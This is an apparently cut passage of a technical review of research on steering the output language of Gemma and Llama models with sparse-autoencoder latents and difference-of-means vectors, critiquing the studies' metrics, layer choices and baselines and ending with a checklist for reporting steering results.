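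Checks on the output language fit this account. The study used an automatic language identifier and counted a translation as failed if the output was empty, not clearly in any one language, or not in the target language. For English to Chinese, the failure rate was 35.6% normally, 21.9% with the latent doubled and 52.9% with it zeroed. For Chinese to English, the corresponding rates were 15.8%, 11.8% and 17.2%. The Chinese-to-English rates probably miss some failures, because an English summary of a Chinese passage is in the target language and would count as a translation.

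The examples also suggest that the latent affects whether the model translates more than it affects which words the model chooses. Given a news passage about strikes in Germany, the unmodified model described the article in English before translating it into Chinese. The model began translating almost immediately when the latent was doubled, but when it was zeroed, the model commented on the passage in English and never translated it. In another example, the model still produced a translation after some English text with the latent zeroed. Zeroing the latent makes translation less likely but evidently doesn't always prevent it.

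### The same pattern in Gemma 3

The study repeated the procedure on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B with dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2. By coincidence, 22 latents again appeared in all four searches, and one of them, latent 2456 in layer 20, stood out. Doubling it raised COMET in 22 of the 23 settings, by up to 2.50 points, and zeroing it lowered COMET in the same 22, by up to 4.95. The exception was Arabic to English with an Arabic instruction, where neither change had a significant effect. The gains are smaller than in Gemma 2, perhaps because Gemma 3 already translates much better and has less room to improve.

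The two models' results differ in one respect, although *Recurrence Is Not Enough* describes them as identical. In Gemma 2, no other recurring latent both raised COMET when doubled and lowered it when zeroed in all four settings, but in Gemma 3 six others did. One of them, latent 11066 in layer 18, raised COMET by 0.58 to 0.95 points when doubled and lowered it by 0.46 to 1.95 when zeroed. If the direction of each change were random, a latent would get all eight right only once in 256 tries, so six out of 21 is far more than we would expect by chance, even allowing for the overlap between the settings. Gemma 3 probably spreads the signal to translate over several latents, with one much stronger than the rest.

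### Is the effect specific to translation?

To test whether latent 5717 helps with translation specifically or improves output in general, the study doubled the latent's activation while Gemma 2 summarised articles in four languages and picked out names in five. The changes were small and inconsistent, which is evidence against a general improvement.

The evidence that doubling does no harm is weaker, because the model was so poor at both tasks that its scores had little room to fall. Its summaries scored between 0.007 and 0.131 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling also has no effect where a latent is inactive, and latent 5717 may well be inactive on these prompts. A harder test would be to add a fixed amount of the latent's direction on tasks that the model can do. If the model then began translating text that it was supposed to summarise,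 this would also be direct evidence that the latent can start a translation on its own.

### What happened to the original latents

Latents 2291 and 3517, the two that Wu and colleagues highlighted, are not among the 22. They are also missing from the 42 latents that the later study found for English to Chinese with an English instruction, the same kind of setting where Wu and colleagues found them. The later study never reports changing either latent, so their absence doesn't show that the original results were wrong.

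As described, the two searches used different prompt positions in the first stage, and the later one also required a mean activation above 10. These differences may matter, and the searches may also have used dictionaries with different L0s. If so, latent numbers wouldn't correspond between the dictionaries, and latent 5717 could closely resemble one of the original latents. Comparing decoder directions within the same layer would show whether a latent has a counterpart in the other dictionary. Latents from different layers are harder to match this way, so researchers would also have to check whether both are active on the same prompts and whether zeroing one reduces the activation of the other.

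The other 21 recurring latents may still be relevant, even though each failed the test individually. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* changed one latent at a time, and some of the 21 may be redundant, as the two French latents may be. Zeroing all 21 together would test this if the researchers compared the result with zeroing 21 equally active latents from outside the list.

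## Changing the output language with language latents

Doubling latent 5717 makes Gemma 2 more likely to translate, but the prompt still has to name the language. Researchers have also tried to switch the output language without naming it, by steering with language-specific latents while the model writes. The ablation experiments measured how badly the model predicts French text without its French latents. Steering tests whether adding a French latent is enough to make the model write French.

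A Chinese latent is normally inactive on an English prompt, so doubling its activation would have no effect. Chou and colleagues therefore add a fixed amount to one latent at one layer. Deng and colleagues add a steering vector computed without any dictionary, and use the latents only to select the tokens that receive it.

### Adding a fixed amount to one latent

Chou and colleagues reuse Δ, the target-minus-English difference from their ranking. For a chosen latent j, they write

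z′_j = z_j + Δ_j

h′ = h + g(z′ − z)

Here h is the residual stream vector after the chosen layer, z is the list of latent activations for h, and g is the decoder. Only latent j changes, so the only nonzero entry of z′ − z is Δ_j.

The second formula is unclear about the decoder's offset, b_dec. If g includes the offset, the result is h + Δ_j d_j + b_dec, and the activation changes even when Δ_j is zero. The change has to pass through the decoder weights alone:

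h′ = h + Δ_j d_j

*Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method the same way. Decoding z and z′ separately and adding the difference would give the same result, because the offset cancels.

In the invented dictionary from the introduction, latent A is the French latent and has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). For an English token with h = (1, 0, 2), A's value before the threshold is applied is 0.6. This is below the threshold of 1, so A is inactive. If Δ is 5, steering gives (1, 0, 2) + (3, 4, 0) = (4, 4, 2), and A's value rises to 5.6. With an offset of (0, 0, 1), the literal formula would give (4, 4, 3), which also moves the token along the direction of latent B, the weather latent.

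Chou and colleagues add the change to the activation h rather than replacing h with its reconstruction, so they keep the part of h that the dictionary misses.

They steered the base version of Gemma 2 9B on 500 English prompts adapted from Dolly-15k, a public set of instructions and answers. The prompts are unfinished sentences such as "Inflation affects the society by", which the model continued for up to 50 tokens. They then used FastText, an automatic language identifier, to check whether each output was in the target language. For comparison, they gave the instruction-tuned 9B the same prompts, each preceded by an instruction such as "Please generate in Chinese".

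| Target language | Steered base model | Prompted instruction-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% |

A base model rarely continues an English sentence in Japanese unprompted, so these results are good evidence that one latent's direction can be enough to switch the output language. They are only weak evidence that steering works better than prompting, because the two columns come from different models and the gap could be due to the models as much as the methods. Chou and colleagues also tried three latents per language at every layer and reported the best one, but they tried only one wording of the prompt.

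Luck in choosing the best latent can't explain much of the gap. With 500 prompts, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so taking the best of three equally good latents would add only about one point on average. Choosing the best layer as well could add a few more points. But the conclusion applies only to the best latent found for each language, and a latent that ranks second or third might have little effect on the output.

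It would also help to know which language the failed outputs were in. If the outputs that should have been in Spanish were mostly in English, the steering was probably too weak. If many were in Portuguese, the latent may partly represent Romance languages in general, which is plausible because the ranking compared Spanish only with English.

### Recalculating the meaning score

Chou and colleagues also measured whether the output stayed on the subject of the prompt. They used LaBSE, a model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, even in different languages. The score is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the English prompt and the output, but outputs in the wrong language score zero.

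The published average therefore mixes two things, how often the language was right and how close the meaning was when it was. If every failure counts as exactly zero, then

mean score = success rate × mean similarity among successes

and dividing the mean score by the success rate gives the similarity among successes. For Chinese this is 0.509 / 0.978 = 0.52 with steering and 0.277 / 0.356 = 0.78 with prompting. Chou and colleagues do not publish these figures. The "successes only" columns below are estimates calculated from their results.

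| Target language | Steering, published mean | Steering, successes only | Prompting, published mean | Prompting, successes only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 0.509 | 0.52 | 0.277 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | 0.435 | 0.46 | 0.444 | 0.74 |
| Spanish | 0.458 | 0.52 | 0.595 | 0.76 |
| French | 0.395 | 0.46 | 0.477 | 0.76 |

Steering does better than prompting for Chinese in the published means, and about as well for Japanese. Among successful outputs, prompting does better in all four languages, by 0.24 to 0.30.

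The estimate assumes that each success rate and mean score describe the same outputs. If the best similarity came from one latent or layer and the best success rate from another, dividing one by the other would be wrong. The published confidence intervals offer a partial check. For Chinese prompting, the interval of ±0.033 implies that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.38. If 64.4% of the scores were zero and the rest were all 0.78, the standard deviation would be 0.37, so the numbers are consistent. The Japanese estimate is less certain because the paper's text gives a prompting success rate of 65%, while its table gives 59.8%. Using 65% would lower the estimate from 0.74 to 0.68.

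The gap could arise even if steering doesn't damage the content. An output that merely translates the prompt would score very high, and higher than a good continuation, which adds something new. An instruction-tuned model asked to "generate in Chinese" might well translate or restate the prompt. Prompting for Chinese also succeeded on only about a third of the prompts, and these may be the easier ones.

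Chou and colleagues argue that steering preserves meaning because two unsteered English outputs from the same prompt have a similarity of only 0.456, about the same as the steered scores. But that figure compares two outputs, while the steered scores compare an output with its prompt. The right baseline would be the similarity between each prompt and its unsteered English continuation.

Their sample outputs show the quality better. Many are fluent and relevant, including the continuations, in all four languages, of a sentence about why artificial intelligence is important. Others would count as successes despite obvious faults. The Chinese continuation about inflation moves on to ventilation ducts, whose Chinese name starts with the same character, and ends with a coup. Another Chinese output turns a sentence about replicating experiments into a multiple-choice question, then adds a second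 question about wind farm equipment. A Japanese output about online education starts sentences with the English words "It" and "They". FastText can't detect the problems in the two Chinese outputs, and a similarity score may not reveal them either if the output mentions the right topic.

### Steering and prompting in the same model

An earlier test on Gemma 2 gave much worse results. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Tool for Steering the Output Language* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Waseda University, reported that steering the base version of Gemma 2 2B produced the desired language 49% of the time. The prompt was to translate an English sentence into "a target language", without naming one, so the choice had to come from the steering. The 49% is an average over five languages, with rates ranging from 77% for Spanish to 4% for Japanese.

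A year later, the same group returned to the task with both sizes of Gemma 2 in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They also prompted the same base model with the language named, a baseline that Chou and colleagues did not include. Each cell below gives the share of outputs in the target language, followed by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Each result comes from 100 outputs.

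| Target language | 2B steered, 2025 | 2B steered, 2026 | 2B prompted, 2026 | 9B steered, 2026 | 9B prompted, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 77% / 0.6 | 96% / 10.6 | 100% / 30.8 | 80% / 10.3 | 98% / 32.2 |
| French | 74% / 0.5 | 92% / 13.9 | 99% / 44.3 | 86% / 16.8 | 97% / 46.7 |
| Chinese | 74% / 0.2 | 96% / 5.7 | 94% / 18.4 | 92% / 7.4 | 92% / 25.3 |
| German | 14% / 0.4 | 97% / 10.0 | 100% / 36.2 | 100% / 13.3 | 97% / 39.1 |
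| Japanese | 4% / 0.1 | 98% / 5.1 | 99% / 24.7 | 99% / 10.5 | 100% / 31.0 |

The experiments in both years used the same steering formula, a multiple of one latent's decoder direction, so the improvement on the 2B model must come from the choice of latent and the steering strength. In 2025, Zwirner and colleagues searched Neuronpedia's descriptions for language names and tuned the strength by hand, ending up with values between 75 and 95. In 2026, Zwirner and colleagues ranked latents on 1,000 parallel sentences with a score similar to ν and used that score as the strength. They tried the top three latents at every layer and kept the best.

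Their score uses the median activation over each sentence's tokens, whereas ν uses a mean. A latent that is inactive on more than half of a sentence's tokens has a median of zero, so the score favours latents that stay active through most of the text. This may suit steering, which is applied continuously. The change for German and Japanese also suggests that written descriptions are a poor guide to which latent makes the model write in a language.

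The 2025 paper suggested that the 2B model's output was incoherent partly because the model is small and was trained mostly on English. The later results make this less likely to be the main explanation, because BLEU rose from below 1 to between 5 and 14 in the same model.

Both papers also compare latents with an earlier method that steers with individual neurons, and latents did better on average in both. But the neuron results for the 2B model vary a lot between the papers. Steering with neurons produced Japanese 34% of the time in the first paper and never in the second, and it produced Chinese 24% of the time in the first and 3% in the second. The method is evidently very sensitive to the setup, so it is a poor basis for comparison.

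Prompting is a stronger alternative. The base models produced the right language at least 92% of the time when the prompt named it, which suggests that prompting's low success rates in Chou and colleagues' experiment were due more to the task than to an inability to follow language instructions. An instruction to generate in Chinese followed by an unfinished English sentence is ambiguous, and completing the sentence in English is a reasonable response.

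Prompting also scored about three times as high on BLEU. Zwirner and colleagues report that most steered outputs contained a correct translation, but that the model then continued with meaningless text. They scored the first 128 tokens of each output, so the extra text could account for much of the gap. If 88 tokens of unrelated text follow a perfect 40-token translation, only about 31% of the output's words match the reference, and BLEU falls from 100 to about 30. Scoring only the first sentence of each output would show how good the translations themselves are.

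Steering works better when the prompt contains a lot of English. Zwirner and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a passage and a question in English and wanted the answer in another language.

| Answers in the target language | Steering | Prompting | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 38% | 36% | 84% |
| Spanish | 80% | 29% | 95% |
| Chinese | 82% | 20% | 96% |

Wong and colleagues found something similar with Gemma 3 and Llama. Naming the language in the prompt worked better than any steering method for translating single sentences, but after a long English passage the models almost always answered in English despite the instruction. Neither group ran this test on Gemma 2. If Gemma 2 behaves the same way, steering would be most useful as a supplement to a prompt that the model might not follow on its own.

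### Using latents to switch a steering vector on and off

Deng and colleagues steer with a difference-of-means vector, which they calculate directly from the residual stream:

v = mean activation in the target language − mean activation in the source language

The source is the language of the text the model receives, and the target is the language it should write in. The paper defines the vector as source minus target, although the stated aim is to move from source to target. Adding that vector would push the text further towards the source language. A later passage swaps the letters for the two languages, so the same formula becomes target minus source, which makes sense given the aim.

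This vector is closely related to the single-latent method. Any activation equals its reconstruction plus a remainder, so if the averages for v and for each latent's Δ use the same text and weighting,

v = [sum of Δ_j d_j over all latents] + (mean remainder in target − mean remainder in source)

where Δ_j is now latent j's average in the target language minus its average in the source language. The decoder's offset cancels. Chou and colleagues add one term of this sum, while a difference-of-means vector contains all of them, plus any difference between the languages that the dictionary fails to capture. It can therefore include information that one latent misses, but also incidental differences, such as how often each language uses commas.

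Deng and colleagues do not add v to every token. They use the two top-ranked latents for the source language as a gate:

x′ = x + v, if both source-language latents are active on x

x′ = x, otherwise

Suppose the model has to continue a French text in Japanese. Both French latents are active on a French token, so the Japanese-minus-French vector is added at that token. Once the model starts writing Japanese, the French latents should become inactive, which stops the steering. If the model switches back to French, they reactivate and the steering resumes. An ungated vector would steer every token, including those already in Japanese.

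The gate also makes it easier to steer at several layers. If the vector at one layer removes enough of the French signal, the French latents at the next layer stay inactive and the token gets no second vector. Without the gate, steering at three consecutive layers would add three vectors to every token, which can move activations far outside their normal range.

### How well the gated vectors worked

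Deng and colleagues built their vectors from 100 FLORES sentences per language and tested them on 500 others. In the main task, the model had to continue a text in a different language, and they used a language identifier to check whether it did. They compared an ungated vector at one layer with gated vectors at three consecutive layers.

| Language | 2B, one ungated layer | 2B, three gated layers | 9B, one ungated layer | 9B, three gated layers |
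| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 92.1% | 95.8% | 82.2% | 96.2% |
| French | 92.6% | 96.7% | 85.3% | 94.6% |
| Portuguese | 84.2% | 84.4% | 76.4% | 86.1% |
| Japanese | 86.1% | 89.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| Korean | 95.2% | 95.4% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| Thai | 85.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% | 85.6% |
| Vietnamese | 91.1% | 91.3% | 83.6% | 95.3% |
| Chinese | 84.7% | 71.9% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Arabic | 88.3% | 81.3% | 84.2% | 78.3% |
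| Average | 88.9% | 88.5% | 84.0% | 88.1% |

For the 2B model, the gated method does better than the ungated vector in seven of nine languages but slightly worse on average, because the losses for Chinese and Arabic are larger than any of the gains. Three of the seven gains are only 0.2 points, or one output in 500. The case for gating is stronger in the 9B model, where Spanish and Vietnamese improved by more than ten points, though Thai, Chinese and Arabic got worse. The ungated vector, which doesn't use the latents, already succeeds at least 76% of the time in every case.

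The gate helps most clearly on text in other languages, which the steering should not affect. Loss on this text was lower with the gate in all nine cases for the 2B model and in eight of nine for the 9B model.

Deng and colleagues do not make clear whether each language in their table is the source or the target, which makes the failures harder to explain. If Chinese is the source, its second-ranked latent may often be inactive on Chinese tokens, so the gate stays closed when it should open. If Chinese is the target, the gates depend on the other languages' latents, and the problem must have another cause, perhaps the vectors or the choice of layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate for Chinese rose from 77.0% to 91.2%, so the failure isn't a general property of the language or the method.

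Comparing three gated layers with one ungated layer also changes both the gating and the number of layers. Deng and colleagues omitted ungated steering at several layers from this task because it had done badly in another, where steering had to make the model name a particular wrong language for a text. In that task, adding layers made the ungated method worse and the gated method better. This is good evidence that the gate helps when steering several layers, but it doesn't establish that the gate helps at a single layer, or how much of the improvement for Spanish came from the extra layers.

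### Testing the gate at a single layer

Wong and colleagues made the single-layer comparison in other models. Like the Waseda group, they used a translation prompt that doesn't name the target language, and they averaged the results over twelve target languages and three datasets. They calculated a combined score by multiplying the share of outputs in the right language by the BLEU score of those outputs.

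| Model | Right language, ungated | Right language, gated | Combined score, ungated | Combined score, gated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 53.5% | 38.5% | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.3% | 37.7% | 23.9 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 67.6% | 22.2 | 22.6 |

The gate clearly hurts performance in both Gemma 3 models and makes little difference to the combined score in Llama. But the source language was always English, which Deng and colleagues had left out of their experiments, and good English latents are hard to find. Wong and colleagues also steered only the last token at each step of generation. If the chosen English latents are inactive at that token, the model isn't steered and continues in English.

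The difference between the models might also come from the English latents. Llama's top-ranked ones could be general latents that are active on nearly every token, which would keep the gate open almost all the time and make the two methods nearly identical. Reporting how often the gate opened would test this, and the same measurement on Chinese and Arabic text could help explain Gemma 2's failures there. For now, gating looks least reliable for steering away from English, which is probably the most common use.

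Plain difference-of-means vectors are a hard baseline to beat for any method that uses a dictionary. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested steering the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B into 32 languages, using a combined score from 0 to 100 for answering in the right language and giving a relevant answer. The plain vector averaged 84.5 and prompting scored 67.7. A version of the vector calculated from the latents' average activations scored 42.3.

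That version corresponds to the sum over latents in the formula for v, without the remainder. Wong and colleagues tested a similar pair. On Gemma 3 4B, the combined scores were 23.2 for the latent version and 23.9 for the plain vector. On Llama, they were 4.7 and 22.2. If both calculations were sound, the Llama dictionaries must miss much of what separates the languages, while the Gemma 3 dictionaries capture most of it. Dictionary quality may matter for Gemma 2 as well, since *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) found that dictionaries trained on multilingual text steered the 9B model better than English-only ones.

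## Choosing the layer and the dictionary, and measuring what steering costs

The high success rates for steering Gemma 2 9B with a single latent come from the best of its 42 layers. Chou and colleagues saw very little effect in the early layers. For Spanish and French, the meaning scores were highest at layers 29 to 36. Scores for Chinese and Japanese varied more from layer to layer but were also good at these depths. The scores rose sharply at layer 23 and again at layer 29, then levelled off and declined. Because outputs in the wrong language score zero, a sharp rise may mean only that steering has started to switch the language.

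### Why late latents steer better

A latent can be a reliable sign of French text and still do little to make the model write French. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured these two properties separately for 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They listed the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most, using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier vector. A latent's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the latent while the model read "In my experience," and measured how much more probable the highest-ranked token on the list became.

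In the first half of both models, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and in the layers between, both scores were low. The last third of the 9B model begins at layer 28, which fits Chou and colleagues' results well.

In one of their examples, strongly amplifying a layer 8 latent for the word "primary" made the model write "school" over and over, as if the preceding word were "primary". Amplifying a layer 22 latent for "hair" to a suitable strength instead produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

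Language may be a partial exception. A model that has just read French usually continues in French, so a latent that merely makes the prompt look French could still change the output language. This might be why Zwirner and colleagues got their best results for Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B from early layers, although late layers were best for the other languages.

Output scores also help to choose between latents in the same layer. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards many different concepts, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the instruction-tuned 9B model's result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting scored about 1.07. The filtered averages leave out concepts whose latents scored below the threshold, so they probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. Twenty tokens are too few to represent a language such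 as French, but researchers could amplify a French latent once and add up the probability of all the tokens that are common in French text.

In both groups' experiments, steering strength tends to increase with depth because it comes from the latents' activation differences. When Zwirner and colleagues halved the strength, both the success rate and BLEU fell sharply. Raising it by half improved the success rate substantially but BLEU only slightly. *CLaS-Bench* found that in Llama 3.1 8B, weak steering is effective in early layers, while later layers need stronger steering. Some early layers may therefore have failed because the strength was wrong for them. A fairer comparison would try several strengths at every layer, each expressed as a fraction of the residual stream vector's length.

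### Tracing a language direction to attention heads

Chou and colleagues also looked for the source of the language latents. The residual stream is a sum, so its component along a latent's direction d is a sum too:

h · d = (starting vector · d) + (each attention output · d) + (each MLP output · d)

An attention output is a sum over heads, so the same calculation gives each head's share. At layer 29, head 12 contributed the most, with 18.61 for the Chinese latent on Chinese text and 20.82 for the French latent on French text. Head 1 was similarly dominant at layer 23. At layer 30, where steering worked well but scores had not jumped, the contributions were smaller and no head stood out. Most of the signal at layers 30 to 33 came from layer 29, so these layers seem to inherit it.

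This evidence is correlational, as Chou and colleagues acknowledge. A large dot product means the head adds a lot along the direction, but the model might write Chinese just as well without that head. Gemma 2 also normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, so a head's raw output differs in scale from what it contributes to the stream.

Steering at layer 29 changes the vector after that layer's attention has run, so head 12 can't amplify the change at the same token. It can respond only after the model has generated some Chinese and processes it as input. The attribution therefore helps explain how the latent becomes active on ordinary Chinese text, but the effect of adding the latent to an English prompt must come from the later layers. Researchers could test both claims by removing head 12's output, first on Chinese text and then while steering. If steering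 still produced Chinese, head 12 would not be necessary for it.

### Does the model settle the language before the content?

If a particular depth determined the model's output language, that would be a natural place to steer. Qian and Scherrer looked for such a depth in the base version of Gemma 3 4B, using the copying method described earlier. They chose passages that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied from the prompt that produced the good translation into the one that produced the bad translation.

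The test for content used pairs of prompts with the same target language, so that copying a vector could not change the output language. At layer 16, a vector from the same passage improved the translation by only 0.43 points more than one from a different passage. At layer 17, the difference was 4.43 points. Accuracy also rose between these layers in a reading test, which used questions that the model had answered correctly in one language but not in another. Copying the vector gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. A vector from a different question gave 26% at layer 17, about the same as guessing.

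The switch to English comes one layer before this. But switching to most other languages became possible only at layers 22 to 24, and even then it often failed. Copying switched at most 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk (a written standard of Norwegian) to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The table shows where each stage begins, and its last column roughly converts the range of relative depths to Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers.

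| Stage | Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5 9B (32) | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Same depth in Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English as the default | 16 | 18 | 13 | 17–24 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 | 18–25 |
| Specific other language | 24 | 28 | 24 | 30–37 |

So the default to English comes before the content, but the choice of a specific other language generally comes after it. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) seems to conflict with this, because in its experiment Italian was settled before the content. The experiment copied vectors from German-to-Italian prompts into French-to-Chinese prompts in Llama 2 7B. From layer 12, the model translated the original word into Italian instead of Chinese. It translated the word from the other prompt only from about layer 16.

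The two findings may be compatible, because Qian and Scherrer found that widely used languages written in Latin script switched early, along with English. Italian probably belongs to this group, so copying from a prompt with Chinese as its target would be a better test of Dumas and colleagues' ordering. Dumas and colleagues also found more overlap between the two stages in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, and they mention a parallel study of factual recall that found the opposite order, so the order may well depend on the model and the task.

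Neither study establishes the order in Gemma 2. Dumas and colleagues used the 2B model only to test whether it could define a word from a representation averaged across languages. Qian and Scherrer used passages that the model translated badly in one direction, which may have made that target language unusually easy to overwrite.

The last row of the table closely matches the layers where Chou and colleagues steered best, which is encouraging. But Spanish and French should belong to the early group, so a late choice of language can't be the whole explanation. Layers after the first in a stage can also be useful, since copying an English vector still worked in much later layers.

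Qian and Scherrer found that changing selected latents at the late layers 24 and 25 hardly ever switched the output between closely related languages, even though 50 decoder directions at those layers captured 91% to 95% of the difference between the Nynorsk and Swedish prompts and between the Ukrainian and Russian ones. Qian and Scherrer intervened on only one token, at the first step of generation. Chou and colleagues steered throughout generation, which may be why their steering worked.

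### A rule for choosing the layer in advance

*Multilingual Steering by Design* proposes a way to choose a layer without trying them all. For each of 21 languages, it subtracts the mean activation in the other languages from the mean in that language. It then calculates the correlation between every pair of these vectors and arranges the results in a matrix. If λ₁ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue,

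multilinguality f = λ₁ / (sum of all the eigenvalues)

separability s = 1 − f

The rule is to steer where the two are equal, at f = 0.5, which in Gemma 2 9B is near layers 14 and 23.

The definition of f doesn't support the paper's interpretation of it as the amount that the languages have in common. Each vector is measured against the other languages, so a weighted sum of the vectors is zero and they can't all point the same way. With only two languages, the vectors would be exact opposites, yet f would be 1, its maximum. If all 21 languages were equally different from one another, f would be 0.05. A value of 0.5 therefore means that a single contrast, with languages on both sides, accounts for half of the variation. That contrast could be script, since 14 of the 21 languages use the Latin alphabet.

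The rule could still predict good layers, whatever f measures. To test it, the researchers prompted the 9B model in one language to translate an English sentence, and steered it towards another language. Each cell below gives the percentage of outputs in the language the model was steered towards, then spBLEU (a version of BLEU suited to many scripts), then COMET.

| Layer | Multilingual dictionary | English-only dictionary | Gemma Scope |
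| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.02 / 1.1 / 4.1 | 0.02 / 1.1 / 4.1 | 74.4 / 8.0 / 49.6 |
| 14 | 54.4 / 24.8 / 73.6 | 52.2 / 24.9 / 73.2 | 45.0 / 15.7 / 61.8 |
| 23 | 24.3 / 19.7 / 58.2 | 21.7 / 18.9 / 55.3 | 25.3 / 12.5 / 44.2 |
| 32 | 17.1 / 15.9 / 47.4 | 13.2 / 15.8 / 46.7 | 30.4 / 16.1 / 52.0 |
| 40 | 0.04 / 2.7 / 9.3 | 0.03 / 2.5 / 8.3 | 0.05 / 4.7 / 13.3 |

Layer 14 is clearly the best for the two new dictionaries. Layer 23 is a much less convincing choice, and with Gemma Scope it does worse than layer 32 on all three measures.

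The spBLEU scores probably cover only outputs in the right language. If they covered all outputs, the 24.3% that succeeded at layer 23 would need to average about 81 for the overall score to be 19.7, which is implausibly high. Multiplying the success rate by spBLEU gives Gemma Scope 6.0, 7.0, 3.2 and 4.9 at the first four layers tested, which supports choosing layer 14 but not layer 23.

With only five layers tested, two random picks would include the best one 40% of the time. The rule also did well in Llama 3.1 8B, where it selected layers 13 to 15. But the steering strength was the same at every layer, so the new dictionaries may have failed almost completely at layer 6 because the steering was too strong there. The layers the rule selects are also far from the 29 to 36 that Chou and colleagues recommend. We can't tell which is right because the two experiments differ in too many ways,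 with one steering with a single latent on English prompts and the other with a whole vector against an instruction in another language.

### Does the dictionary need multilingual training text?

The same paper argues that steering with dictionaries trained on English is unreliable. Its best evidence comes from comparing its own two dictionaries, which differ only in whether they were trained on Wikipedia text in 21 languages or in English. At layer 14, the multilingual dictionary scored 2.2 points higher in success rate and 0.4 higher in COMET, but 0.1 lower in spBLEU. These differences are small, and some of the gain might disappear if the dictionaries were retrained. In Llama, steering with the English-only dictionary produced the right language slightly more often at layers 13 and 15, though with lower translation quality.

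Gemma Scope did worse than both new dictionaries at layer 14 on this task. Its mostly English training text can't be the main reason, because the English-only dictionary did nearly as well as the multilingual one. A lack of training can't be the main reason either. The paper gives 2.1 billion training tokens for its own dictionaries, but 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens come to only 123 million, about a thirtieth of what the 16K Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on. Perhaps the new dictionaries did better because Wikipedia is closer to the test sentences than web text is, or because the fixed steering strength suited them better.

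The ranking also depends on the task. When the model summarised English articles, steering with Gemma Scope at layer 14 produced the right language 57.7% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the multilingual dictionary and 42.9% for the English-only one. The Gemma Scope summaries were also closer in meaning to the references, though they shared slightly less wording with them.

The results for Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Llama, are another reason for caution. In this paper, steering with Llama Scope produced the right language only 0.1% to 2.4% of the time. Zwirner and colleagues steered with single latents from Llama Scope dictionaries of the same width and succeeded 74% to 99% of the time, so the method or its settings must explain much of the failure.

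Gemma Scope has also worked well for language control in other studies: Chou and colleagues and Zwirner and colleagues both report success rates of 80% or more in the 9B model. English-trained dictionaries are evidently good enough to find strong latents for widely used languages. Multilingual training could matter more for languages such as Maltese and Tibetan, which are among the 21. Comparing the two new dictionaries on those languages alone would be more informative than comparing their overall averages.

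### What steering costs on a task

Zwirner and colleagues attribute the lower BLEU scores of steered translations mainly to extra text that the model generates after the translation. BLEU fell by a similar proportion for all five languages in Gemma 2 9B, which fits this explanation. In one Llama example, the model adds the digit 2 after a Spanish translation and repeats it until the output ends. In another, it adds facts about the Beijing Olympics after a Japanese translation about a spacecraft.

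Their question-answering test better measures whether steering damages the model's abilities, though it covered only Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4 judged the answers to 100 questions per language. Each cell shows the percentage of right-language answers that were correct, then the percentage of all answers that were both correct and in the right language.

| Answer language | Steering | Prompting | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
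| German | 71% / 27% | 75% / 27% | 71% / 60% |
| Spanish | 55% / 44% | 62% / 18% | 67% / 64% |
| Chinese | 58% / 46% | 65% / 13% | 57% / 55% |

Among answers in the right language, steering was 4 to 7 points less accurate than prompting. Steering may really reduce accuracy, but the samples are too small to be sure. Prompting produced only 20 answers in Chinese, so its 65% accuracy there has a standard error of about 11 points. The answers also come from different questions, because each method switched the language on a different subset. The second percentage matters more in practice, and combining steering with prompting gives by far the highest value.

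The experiment lacks the most useful baseline, the model's accuracy when it answers the same questions in English without steering. If that were 75%, accuracy would be about 20 points lower with steering into Spanish, but some of the drop would be due to the model's weaker Spanish. Comparing steering with prompting the model to answer the same questions in Spanish would separate this effect from the effect of steering.

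### A checklist for steering results

1. Report how often the output is in the right language, separately for each language, and identify the language of the failures. In *CLaS-Bench*, the high average for plain steering vectors hides scores of only 15.6 for Maltese and 49.8 for Swahili, where prompting scored 68.7 and 83.8.
2. Score meaning only on outputs in the right language, and publish it separately from the success rate. *CLaS-Bench* combines the two with a harmonic mean, so a method that always gets the language right but scores 50 for relevance still gets 67.
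3. Have fluent speakers read a sample of complete outputs, including anything after the answer. Automatic fluency measures based on predictability can give repetitive text a good score.
4. Compare task accuracy with the same model's accuracy in English without steering, and with a prompt that names the target language.
5. Measure the change in loss on text in other languages while the steering is active, including at least one close relative of the target language.
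6. Choose the latent, layer and strength on one set of prompts and test them on another. With 100 outputs and a true success rate of 90%, the best of ten equally good candidates will appear about five points better than it is.

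## Judging whether safety training carries over between languages

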